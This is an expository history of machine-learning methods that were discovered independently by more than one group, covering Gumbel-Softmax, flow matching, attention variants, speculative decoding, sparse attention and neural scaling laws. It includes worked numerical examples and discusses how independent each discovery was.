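In November 2016 two groups replaced the jump with the same smooth function. Maddison and colleagues were at DeepMind and Oxford. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, wrote from Google Brain, Cambridge and Stanford. Both used the softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. If πᵢ is the probability of category i and τ is a setting known as the temperature, the output for that category is

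yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Maddison and colleagues wrote α for π and λ for τ, and did not require the α values to sum to 1. The two papers' expressions are otherwise the same. Both papers also derive the same probability density for the result, though one writes a factor as (n − 1)! and the other as Γ(k), which are equal when n and k are both the number of categories.

The temperature controls how close the output comes to selecting a single category. Suppose three categories have scores of 1, 0 and −1 after the noise is added.

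| Temperature | First category | Second category | Third category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

At a low temperature, the output is close to the single choice the finished model will make, but the gradients vary greatly between draws. A high temperature gives steady gradients, but the output is a blend of categories that the finished model will never use. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training, stopping above zero.

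Jang and colleagues stated that Maddison and colleagues had "independently discovered" the Gumbel-Softmax distribution. Both groups had members at Google companies, so contact was possible, but there is no evidence that the idea passed between them. Both papers build on the reparameterization trick, citing Kingma and Welling as well as Rezende and colleagues. Both also take the Gumbel-max trick from earlier work, including a 2014 paper by Maddison, so Jang's group drew on his research even if they developed the smooth version independently.

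Maddison and colleagues noted that software libraries that compute gradients automatically had also become available. With such a library, a researcher writes only the forward calculation, and any new operation with a usable gradient works at once in every model. The older estimators for discrete choices needed special code. They argued that these libraries made it much more valuable to find smooth substitutes for operations without a usable gradient. This explains why two groups would want a smooth version of the same discrete choice in 2016, and the softmax was already the standard smooth replacement for picking a maximum.

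The groups used the formula differently. Jang and colleagues added a "straight-through" variant, which makes a discrete choice in the forward pass but uses the smooth formula's gradient in the backward pass. This suits tasks that require a definite choice, such as picking a move in a game. Maddison and colleagues were more careful about the variational bound. They replaced its discrete probabilities with the density of the smooth variable, so the training objective remained a meaningful bound for the relaxed model. Jang and colleagues kept a discrete prior and conceded that their objective was no longer a true bound, but found that training still improved the real one.

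Their reported results also differ, but they compared their methods with different estimators, so the difference doesn't show that one version works better. For a variational autoencoder with 20 ten-way choices, trained on MNIST, Jang and colleagues got a loss of 101.5, against 107.0 for the best existing estimator they tested. Maddison and colleagues reported only that their method was competitive, sometimes better and sometimes worse than the alternatives. But their comparison included VIMCO, a strong estimator that uses several samples at a time, which Jang and colleagues had left out because they were testing single-sample methods.

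Both names survived for a while. *Stochastic Sequential Neural Networks with Structured Inference* (2017) uses "Gumbel-Softmax" for the method and "Concrete" for the distribution in the same paragraph. By 2020, *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* used only Jang's term, Gumbel-Softmax, and described the estimator as widely used. Its example is the RelaxedOneHotCategorical function in Google's TensorFlow library, whose name uses neither group's term.

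### Straight paths from noise to data

The third cluster concerns models that turn noise into data gradually. A continuous normalizing flow, introduced in 2018, treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. A network gives a velocity for every position and every time between 0 and 1. To generate an image, a computer starts at a random point and follows the velocities from time 0 to time 1. Training such a network took a lot of computation because it required simulating this path and backpropagating through every step. *CaFlow* (2025) explains that the newer methods simulate the path only when generating, not during training.

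They do so by fixing the journey in advance. Take a noise point X₀ and a data point X₁, and join them with a straight line:

Xₜ = (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁

A point moving along this line has the constant velocity X₁ − X₀. Training picks a random pair and a random time, and adjusts the network v to reduce the squared error

‖v(Xₜ, t) − (X₁ − X₀)‖²

This is ordinary regression without simulation. The network receives only the current position and time, not the pair, and many lines may cross at the same place. For example, in one dimension, a line from −1 to 3 passes through 1 at the halfway time with velocity 4, and a line from 2 to 0 passes through 1 at the same time with velocity −2. If these are the only two lines through that point and are equally common, the best prediction is the average of their velocities, 1.

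These average velocities carry noise to realistic data because they move the right amount of probability through each place at each time. This holds even though a point that follows them may leave the line it started on. The regression finds the average because its expected squared error splits into the network's distance from the average velocity and the spread of the individual velocities around that average, which training cannot change. Fitting the individual velocities is therefore equivalent to fitting their average, which *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) calls a key observation of Lipman and colleagues.

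Three groups published versions of flow matching in the autumn of 2022. Liu, Gong and Liu called theirs rectified flow in *Flow Straight and Fast*. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden presented stochastic interpolants in *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants*. Lipman and colleagues followed with *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*.

| Version | First public | Path from noise to data | Distinctive emphasis |
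|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified flow | September 2022 | Straight line | Retraining to make the flow straighter |
| Stochastic interpolants | September 2022 | Any smooth curve joining the two points | A general theory of such paths |
| Flow matching | October 2022 | A cloud of noise that shrinks onto a data point | Regression on paths for single data points |

The versions share a regression and differ mainly in what they add to it. For example, a general interpolant can weight the noise by cos(πt/2) and the data by sin(πt/2), which gives a curved path from the noise to the data. The later *Stochastic Interpolants* (2023) extends the approach into a common framework for flows and for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

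Liu and colleagues added a procedure that is not part of the basic regression. Because lines cross, the learned flow bends, and following a bend accurately takes many small steps. They used the trained flow to move noise points to their destinations, paired each start with its end, and trained again on those pairs. They proved that the new pairing never increases any convex transport cost. The resulting paths were nearly straight, and a straight path at constant speed can be followed in a single step. For example, a point at −1 with velocity 4 lands on 3. They reported high-quality images from one step, and also used the method to turn one kind of image into another without starting from noise.

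It is harder to establish whether the three groups worked independently than it is for the variational autoencoder. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* cites the rectified flow paper, but its reference list also includes a paper dated 2023, so the list comes from a revision and does not show what Lipman's group knew in October 2022. Lipman's earlier work is better evidence. In July 2022 he and others, including Ben-Hamu, had presented a conference paper on matching flows to probability paths on curved spaces, so his group was well on the way to flow matching before either of the September preprints appeared. The discovery was probably concurrent, though someone who saw a September preprint could still have adjusted a paper before posting it in October.

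That July paper was also one of the precursors. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024), by Lipman and others, traces this line of work back to the amount of computation needed to train continuous flows. Researchers tried to remove the simulation in 2021 and 2022, and these attempts led to the modern algorithms. The guide credits all three 2022 papers with flow matching and lists three more from 2023 as part of the same development. Lipman had the most to gain from a narrower account, so his sharing the credit is good evidence that the methods are close enough to count as duplicates.

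"Flow matching" has become the usual name for the family. The guide lists uses in images, video, speech, proteins and robotics, though the image-generation paper on its list, by Esser and colleagues, has "rectified flow" in its title. Some papers divide credit less evenly than the guide does. *Symmetrical Flow Matching* (2025) attributes the framework to Lipman's and Liu's groups without mentioning Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* uses Lipman's name for the method but writes the path as a general interpolant between noise and data, much as Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden did.

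## Attention variants and faster inference, 2014 to 2025

Attention, the central operation of the transformer, combines many stored vectors into one, giving the most weight to those most relevant to the current step. Several groups arrived at it in 2014 while working on different problems. Once transformers had become large and expensive to run, groups repeatedly ran into the same limits on memory, speed or text length and published similar ways around them.

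### Attention as a weighted average

Each stored item has a key, which is used to find it, and a value, which is what the lookup returns. A third vector, the query, describes what to look for. The network scores each item by the dot product of the query and the item's key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

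output = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

Suppose two items have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values 10 and 20. A query of (2, 1) gives them scores of 2 and 1. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is about 12.7.

In a transformer the values are vectors too, and the network computes a query, a key and a value from every word, using a separate set of trained parameters for each. In a language model, each word looks up only itself and the words before it. (Transformers also divide the scores by the square root of the key's length, which leaves the principle unchanged.)

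Attention returns a weighted average of the values, which changes smoothly with the query and the keys, so backpropagation can train the whole lookup. Returning only the value with the highest score would block the backward pass, as discrete choices do in generative models.

### Three systems from the autumn of 2014

The first of the three came from machine translation. Encoder-decoder systems encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their output got much worse as sentences grew longer. In September 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio attributed this to the single vector in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* and proposed keeping one vector for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, their decoder scored all of these vectors with a small network, applied a softmax to the scores and used the results as weights to average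 the vectors.

They tested the change on English-to-French translation using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. A version trained on sentences of at most 30 words scored 21.50, better than the older design trained on sentences of up to 50 words. After more training, the best model reached 28.45, below the 33.30 of Moses, a conventional phrase-based system, but it scored slightly higher than Moses on sentences without unknown words.

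In October, *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) presented a DeepMind system meant to learn simple algorithms, such as copying and sorting, from examples. It joined a network to a separate memory, a table of vectors that the network could read and write. To read by content, the network produced a key, equivalent to the query above, and compared it with every row using cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A softmax over the similarities gave the weights for an average of the rows. The system could also shift its focus to neighbouring rows and erase or overwrite what it had stored.

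*Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) described a system built at Facebook to answer questions about long texts. The system stored each sentence in its own slot. To answer "Where is the milk now?", it first found the sentence in which Joe left the milk, then used that sentence and the question to find where he had last been. On the hardest version of this task, the system had an error rate of 0.6% with two lookups, compared with 83% for a recurrent network.

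The Facebook paper became public on 15 October, just before the DeepMind paper, as Weston and colleagues later noted. *Memory Networks Weston et al. 2015* (2016), a blog summary, suggested that the two groups had worked independently and that this was perhaps an idea whose time had come. The dates are consistent with this, but the blog offers no other evidence.

But the two systems use different lookups. Facebook's original system chose the single best-matching sentence, so its developers couldn't train the choice by backpropagation from the answer alone and had to label the sentences that supported each answer in the training data. Someone without such labels could not have used it in place of DeepMind's system.

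Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), including Weston, closed this gap the following March in *End-To-End Memory Networks*. They replaced the hard choice with a softmax-weighted average and no longer needed the labels. With 1,000 training questions per task, the average error was 12.6%, against 6.7% for the version with labels. They scored each item with a dot product and used one vector to match it and another to return its content, as transformers do with keys and values. They called their memory "analogous" to the attention mechanism of Bahdanau's group.

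The translation system and the Neural Turing Machine are much closer. Both take a softmax over similarity scores and average the stored vectors, and either paper alone would have been enough to introduce that operation. It is harder to say how independent they were. A December revision of the DeepMind paper lists Bahdanau's work among its important precursors, but this doesn't establish what the group knew when it first posted the paper in October. Graves also had his own precursor, a 2013 network that generated handwriting and used a soft, trainable window to select which character to write next. That window could only move forwards along the text. Bahdanau and colleagues cited it as a similar approach and explained that translation also requires moving backwards, because languages order their words differently.

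The first version of the Facebook group's paper already describes Bahdanau's model as a special case of a memory network, one whose memory covers a single sentence, so the group certainly knew of the translation system by the time it posted. It could still have had its own design before September, and the design's hard choice among memories suggests that the group did not take the lookup from Bahdanau.

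### Linear attention and the fast weights of the 1990s

Full attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, found a way to make the work grow only in proportion to length. They replaced exp(q · k) with a product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a simple function that keeps the entries of a vector positive. The sum over past words can then be regrouped so that the query comes last:

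Σⱼ vⱼ (φ(kⱼ) · φ(q)) = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ φ(kⱼ)) φ(q)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, a table of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. The sum in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so a program can keep it as a running total, add one table for each new word and discard the individual keys and values. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported performance similar to ordinary transformers, and generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences.

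In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber published much the same mechanism as linear attention under the name of fast weights. One network, with ordinary "slow" weights, continually rewrote the weights of a second network as the input came in, so the second network's weights served as a short-term memory. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) compares the equations of the two systems.

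| Step | Fast weights, 1991 | Linear attention, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute from the input x | Two vectors, a and b | Key k, value v and query q |
| Write to the memory W | W becomes σ(W + a ⊗ b) | W becomes W + v ⊗ φ(k) |
| Read from the memory | Wx | Wφ(q), divided by a running total of similarities |

If σ and φ leave their inputs unchanged, the write steps are identical. Schmidhuber was arguing for his own priority, as he had over backpropagation, but in this case readers can check the algebra.

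The equivalence holds for transformers without a softmax but not for ordinary ones, because no φ with a finite number of entries reproduces the softmax's exponential exactly. This is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. The 1991 system also had no separate query and used the input itself to read its memory.

It also lacked the division in the last row, which Schlag and colleagues acknowledge by calling the systems equivalent "apart from normalisation". Without the division, a lookup returns a sum that can be far larger than any stored value. In the example with values of 10 and 20, the memory after both writes is (10, 20), and the query (2, 1) returns 10 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 40. Dividing by the total similarity, 2 + 1, gives 13.3, close to the softmax's 12.7.

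The two papers also differ in purpose. Katharopoulos's group wanted to speed up a model that people already used, and worked out how to train it on all the words of a text in parallel with constant memory. The 1991 paper described the memory but not a faster transformer, since transformers did not yet exist.

This looks like a rediscovery after nearly 30 years. The related-work section of the 2020 paper doesn't mention fast weights, though the connection could have been found in earlier work. Ba and colleagues had pointed out a relation between fast weights and attention in 2016, and the final version of *Memory Networks* had already cited Schmidhuber's 1992 paper as a kind of memory. The 2020 paper cites one piece of concurrent work, by Shen and colleagues, who used linearised attention to detect objects in images. Schlag and colleagues date that work to 2018, so it was probably an earlier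 result too.

As with Linnainmaa and backpropagation, the first discovery seems to have contributed little to the second. Linear attention was worth finding in 2020 because transformers had become successful but needed a lot of computation to run on long texts.

Recognising the duplicate later helped Schlag's group identify a limit on linear attention, because researchers had long studied memories made of outer products. Such a memory can store associations without mixing them only if their keys are at right angles to one another, and there can be no more such keys than each key has entries. The keys in the example have two entries each, so two keys are the most it can hold without mixing. Adding a third item with the key (1, 1) and the value 30 changes the memory to (40, 50). Looking up the first key then returns 40 instead of 10, or 20 after normalisation.

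Adding also makes it hard to correct an entry. If a program stores 10 under the key (1, 0) and later needs to change it to 15, adding 15 leaves 25. Schlag and colleagues instead read the old value first and added only a fraction of the difference between the new value and the old one. The network computes that fraction. A fraction of 1 gives 15, and one half gives 12.5. This is the error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, applied to a memory while the model runs. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, still uses a refined version of the rule in three out of every four attention layers.

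### Exact attention in less memory

Linear attention was one response to an engineering bottleneck that anyone running large transformers could measure. Such a bottleneck gives many groups the same problem and the same test of success at once. Fewer solutions are possible when the new method must produce the same output as the old one.

Memory was such a bottleneck. For a text of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), full attention produces about 268 million scores, and standard software stored them all before taking the average. There is no need to. Suppose the exponentials of three scores are 1, 3 and 4, and the values are 8, 4 and 2. A program can go through them in order and keep only two running totals:

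1. The weighted values add up to 8, then 20, then 28.
2. The weights add up to 1, then 4, then 8.
3. One division at the end gives 28 / 8 = 3.5, the exact weighted average.

The exponential of a large score can exceed the biggest number the computer can represent. Programs usually prevent this by subtracting the highest score from every score, but they have to go through all the scores first to find it. In 2018, *Online Normalizer Calculation for Softmax*, by Milakov and Gimelshein at Nvidia, showed how to avoid that separate pass. The program subtracts the highest score so far and rescales its running totals whenever it finds a higher one.

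Rabe and Staats (2021), at Google, applied this kind of calculation to attention in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory*, posted in December. At a sequence length of 16,384, they cut attention's memory use by a factor of 59 when running a model and by 32 when computing gradients, at about the same speed as standard attention. In a revision they added that *MnnFast* (2019), a paper on hardware for memory networks, had already postponed the division to the end, so part of their method was a rediscovery.

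*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) followed in May, from a group centred on Stanford. It also works through the scores in blocks, keeps running totals and recomputes the scores in the backward pass instead of storing them, but it is designed mainly for speed. A graphics chip has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one next to its processors, and standard attention spends much of its time moving scores between the two. FlashAttention does the work for each block inside the fast memory. Dao's group reported training GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, up to three times as fast.

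Both methods saved memory, but of the two, only FlashAttention made training faster. The Stanford group cited the Google paper and discussed the differences at length, so it knew of the earlier result by May. There is no record of whether it had its own algorithm by December, so the pair could be a concurrent discovery or partly follow-up work.

### Position interpolation

Another limit was the context window, the longest text a model can handle. Meta released its LLaMA language models in February 2023 with a window of 2,048 tokens, and many people outside the company wanted to use them on longer documents.

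LLaMA represents word order with rotary position encoding, a method from 2021. Before comparing a query with a key, the model rotates each by angles proportional to its position, so their dot product, which gives the attention score, depends on how far apart the two words are. The scores can be badly wrong at distances that did not occur in training.

The remedy is to scale down the positions in a longer text so that they fit within the range used in training. Extending a window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens means multiplying every position by 2,048 / 8,192, or one quarter, so position 6,000 becomes 1,500. Neighbouring words are then a quarter of a step apart, a spacing that did not occur in the original training, but the model adapts to it with a little fine-tuning.

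In June 2023, a hobbyist known as kaiokendev described positional interpolation, a way to extend a language model's context window, in a blog post about training the model SuperHOT. He or she also released a version of the model with an 8,192-token window. Later that month, a Meta group published *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023). In the paper, the group calls the blog post concurrent work and says it heard of the post just before release.

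That account is believable. Meta's experiments covered models of up to 65 billion parameters and context windows of up to 32,768 tokens, which would have been hard to plan, run and write up in the days after the blog post. In a test where the models had to find a number hidden in a long text, fine-tuning without interpolation for more than 10,000 steps extended the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. With interpolation, the models reached the full target length after 200 steps.

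Both use the same formula, and a user who wanted a context window of 8,192 tokens could use either. Meta added a mathematical argument that squeezing positions is much safer than running past the end of the range, and tested the method far more thoroughly. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), a later method for extending context windows, credits both.

The duplication here owes much to common precursors. Once LLaMA and its position encoding were public, one person working outside any laboratory could try the idea with a very small code change and a modest amount of fine-tuning. Most of the results in this section could not have been produced that way.

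### Speculative decoding

A language model normally writes one token at a time, and for each token the computer has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. This reading takes most of the time, so a large model can check several proposed tokens at once in little more time than it takes to produce one. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them together.

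The hard part is to make sure the result has exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone. Let q be the small model's probability for the drafted token and p the large model's. The program accepts the token with probability

min(1, p/q)

If p is 0.3 and q is 0.6, the program accepts the token half the time. If it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave too low a probability, in proportion to p − q, and discards the rest of the draft.

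To see why this works, suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The small model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7.

1. The small model drafts A with probability 0.6 and the program accepts it half the time, so A appears with probability 0.3.
2. The small model drafts B with probability 0.4. The program always accepts it, because the large model rates B more highly.
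3. The program rejects A with probability 0.3 and replaces it with B, the only token that the small model underrated. B therefore appears with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

The generated tokens follow the large model's own probabilities. The gain in speed depends on how often the large model accepts the small model's drafted tokens. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance and the small model drafts four at a time, each check by the large model yields about 3.4 tokens on average.

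Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), at Google, posted *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* at the end of November. They ran the company's 11-billion-parameter model T5-XXL two to three times as fast as a standard implementation. DeepMind followed in February 2023 with *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), which reported a speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

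Both papers use the same acceptance rule and the same correction after a rejection. DeepMind's group wrote that Google's had independently developed a similar algorithm with the same core idea, and that its own paper focused more on models spread over many chips. Google's group also described the DeepMind work as independent. Google owned DeepMind, so the idea could have spread within the company, but each group gave the other full credit and neither had anything to gain by falsely claiming independence. Both methods also had a precursor in a 2018 Google paper on blockwise parallel decoding, which described a way to propose several tokens at once and keep those that the full model would have chosen itself. That earlier method lacked the rule that makes the later ones exact when a model picks its words at random.

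These two methods are the most interchangeable pair in this section. Without the Google paper, developers would have had the same algorithm about two months later, with the same guarantee and nearly the same gain.

### Sparse attention at DeepSeek and Moonshot

By 2025 developers wanted models to process hundreds of thousands of tokens, but even FlashAttention had to compute every attention score. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, published similar solutions within two days of each other in February, a month after releasing competing reasoning models. DeepSeek's was *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and Moonshot's was *MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), short for mixture of block attention.

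Moonshot's and DeepSeek's methods both divide the earlier text into blocks and summarise each block's keys. The model compares the current query with the summaries, then attends in full only to the blocks that score highest. Moonshot's summary is the plain average of a block's keys, and the model always includes the block that contains the current word. DeepSeek trains a small network to produce the summaries. Its model also attends to the summaries and to a window of recent words, and learned gates set how much each of the three contributes.

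| | Native Sparse Attention | MoBA |
|---|---|---|
| What each word attends to | Block summaries, selected blocks, recent words | Selected blocks and its own block |
| Extra parameters | Yes | No |
| Reported gain | 9 times faster forward pass and 6 times faster backward pass at 64,000 tokens | Up to 6.5 times faster reading of a million-token input |

The speed figures can't be compared directly because the groups measured different things at different context lengths. DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model from scratch with its method and found that it matched or beat full attention on most tests. Moonshot converted existing models with some further training and reported that its method was already handling long requests to its chatbot, Kimi.

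Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot could have built its system from the other's preprint in two days, so on dates alone this is one of the clearest concurrent discoveries in the field. They shared a starting point in *Quest* (2024), which selected blocks of text by comparing the query with a summary of each block, but only when running a finished model. DeepSeek and Moonshot both used the selection during training as well, so that the model could learn to work with it.

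The two methods are only partly interchangeable. A company that needs its trained model to handle longer inputs could easily adopt Moonshot's version, whereas DeepSeek's new components make most sense in a model trained with them from the beginning. DeepSeek soon switched from selecting blocks to selecting individual tokens, in the experimental V3.2 model it released in September 2025.

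## Scaling laws, double descent and test-time compute, 1989 to 2025

Researchers have duplicated measurements as well as methods. Several groups have found the same patterns in how a model's error changes with more training data, more parameters or more time to work on an answer. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat such a measurement. But a trend in small models may not hold in large ones, so the scale of each group's experiments matters as much as the date.

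### What a power law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its parameters, its training data or its compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train it. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which making the model ten times larger always multiplies the error by the same factor. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported experiments at OpenAI on transformers with plenty of training data. The loss L of a model with N parameters closely followed

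L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N₀ is a fitted constant of about 88 trillion.

Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line, which is easy to fit and extend. The formula gives a loss of 4.02 for a model with 1 million parameters and 2.83 for one with 100 million.

1. The base-10 logarithms of the two sizes are 6 and 8. Those of the losses are 0.604 and 0.452.
2. The slope of the line is (0.452 − 0.604) / (8 − 6) = −0.076.
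3. For a model with 1 billion parameters, one more step along the line gives 0.452 − 0.076 = 0.376, which corresponds to a loss of 2.38.

The predicted loss of a model with 1 billion parameters is 16% lower than that of a model with 100 million, because 10^−0.076 is about 0.84. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 16%, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

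The line can't continue down to zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. Many scaling laws therefore include a constant term for the error that would remain however large the model became.

### From Bell Labs to OpenAI

At AT&T Bell Laboratories in the early 1990s, training a new network on the full set of 60,000 handwritten digits took three weeks. The researchers had more candidate designs than they could train. Choosing among them using a small sample was risky, because a design that does worse with 10,000 examples may do better with 60,000.

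Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, proposed extrapolating the trend in error as the number of training examples, l, grows. They modelled the error on new examples as a + b/lᵅ and the error on the training examples as a − b/lᵅ. The average of the two is a, the floor for the error on new examples. For example, if the errors are 3% and 1%, the floor is 2%. The difference between them is 2b/lᵅ, which plots against l as a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope of −α.

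They tried the method on a modified version of LeNet, a network for reading digits. From three measurements on smaller training sets, they predicted that the new network's error on the full collection would be less than half the old network's. The full training run agreed well with the prediction.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu tested much larger networks for *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using roughly 50 years of processor time. They found that error fell as a power law in the amount of training data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, with different exponents. For image classification the exponent was about 0.31, so halving the error took around nine times as much data. For word-level language models it was only 0.066, so halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much. Better network designs reduced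 the error at every dataset size but didn't increase the exponent.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied the amount of data, n, and the number of parameters, m, together. Their central formula adds one term for each:

error ≈ a/nᵅ + b/mᵝ + c

If the data term is much larger than the parameter term, adding parameters hardly helps, and vice versa. Their full formula also levels off at the error of random guessing when the model or dataset is very small. In one test, they fitted the formula to image models with up to a sixteenth of the full parameter count, trained on up to an eighth of the images. Its predictions for larger runs were off by 4.5% on average.

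Kaplan and colleagues then studied far larger language models and added compute as a third quantity. They found that a transformer's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference at a given size.

| Group | What they varied | Range | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues, 1993 | Data | Up to 60,000 digits | Small runs can predict the error of a large one |
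| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Data, with the best model size for each amount | A factor of 100 to 1,000 or more in data | Power laws hold across very different tasks |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 | Data and model size together | Language models of about 5,000 to 41 million parameters | One formula covers both |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Model size, data, compute and shape | 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, 22 million to 23 billion tokens | Extra compute should go mainly into larger models |

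The Baidu result looks like a rediscovery, on a much larger scale, of what the Bell Labs group had found. Hestness and colleagues reviewed decades of work on learning curves without mentioning the 1993 paper, and Kaplan and colleagues gave two papers from 2001 as their examples of early work. But the Bell Labs and Baidu groups both cited a common precursor, a 1992 paper in which Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby used statistical physics to calculate how quickly simple networks learn. The theory that the Bell Labs group relied on predicted exponents between one half and one, and the group's measurements agreed. Baidu's exponents were much smaller, and no existing theory explained them.

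From 2017 on, the groups were less independent. Rosenfeld and colleagues described the Baidu study as the most relevant to their work, and Kaplan and colleagues called it perhaps the closest to their own. People also moved between the companies. Dario Amodei, the last author of the OpenAI paper, had been the first author of Baidu's Deep Speech 2 paper, which Hestness and colleagues credited with finding power-law gains from more data in speech recognition. Their co-author Heewoo Jun is also listed on OpenAI's second scaling paper of 2020, according to the references in *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025).

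Rosenfeld's and Kaplan's groups may still have discovered the joint effect of data and model size concurrently. Rosenfeld's preprint appeared in September 2019 and Kaplan's in January 2020, but according to a footnote in the OpenAI paper, Rosenfeld's work appeared after OpenAI's was complete. The formulas support this account, because OpenAI's combines the two quantities differently and has no floor. Kaplan later co-wrote *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), whose acknowledgements thank Jonathan Rosenfeld for useful conversations, but that contact doesn't show what either group knew in 2019.

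The two results are similar in form but less so in evidence. OpenAI's largest model was more than 30 times the size of Rosenfeld's largest language model, so a laboratory deciding in 2020 whether to train a model with 100 billion parameters would have had good reason to prefer OpenAI's experiments.

### The balance of parameters and data

Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A lab with a fixed compute budget must therefore choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text as compute to the power 0.27. Under their rule, a lab with a thousand times the compute would train a model about 155 times as large on about 6.5 times as much text.

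Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
2. They set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that was too small or too large for its budget had a higher loss, so the results formed a valley with the best size at the bottom.
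3. They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the results.

The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Parameters and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of about 32 when compute increases a thousandfold.

To test this, the group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used the same amount of compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

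*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had fewer than two. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the finished model. Developers now often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

The formula in the third method has the same form as Rosenfeld's. Rosenfeld and colleagues had even used theirs to find the cheapest combination of model and data for a given error. In Hoffmann's notation, their answer is

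αA/N^α = βB/D^β

This means moving a little compute from parameters to data, or back, would no longer help. Hoffmann and colleagues solved the same trade-off but cited neither Rosenfeld nor Hestness, and presented the formula as a consequence of a classical way of dividing up a model's error. They probably rediscovered the formula two and a half years later.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann's group had reported for the fit in their third method. The interval for the exponent on model size ran from 0.454 to 0.455, which is very narrow for a few hundred training runs. The other two methods don't depend on this fit, and they also favoured equal growth.

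### Why the correction took two years

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the mistake partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually reduce it on a schedule so that a run ends with small steps. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for all its models. Halfway through such a run, the steps are still large and the loss is higher than in a run planned to stop there, so short runs looked less effective than they were. The distortion was greatest at small budgets, where it favoured smaller models trained for longer. As a result, the best model size seemed to grow faster with budget than it actually does.

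Kaplan and colleagues had tested different learning-rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and concluded that the choice was mostly irrelevant. That was reasonable for the final loss of a full run, but the test didn't reveal the problem with losses measured partway through.

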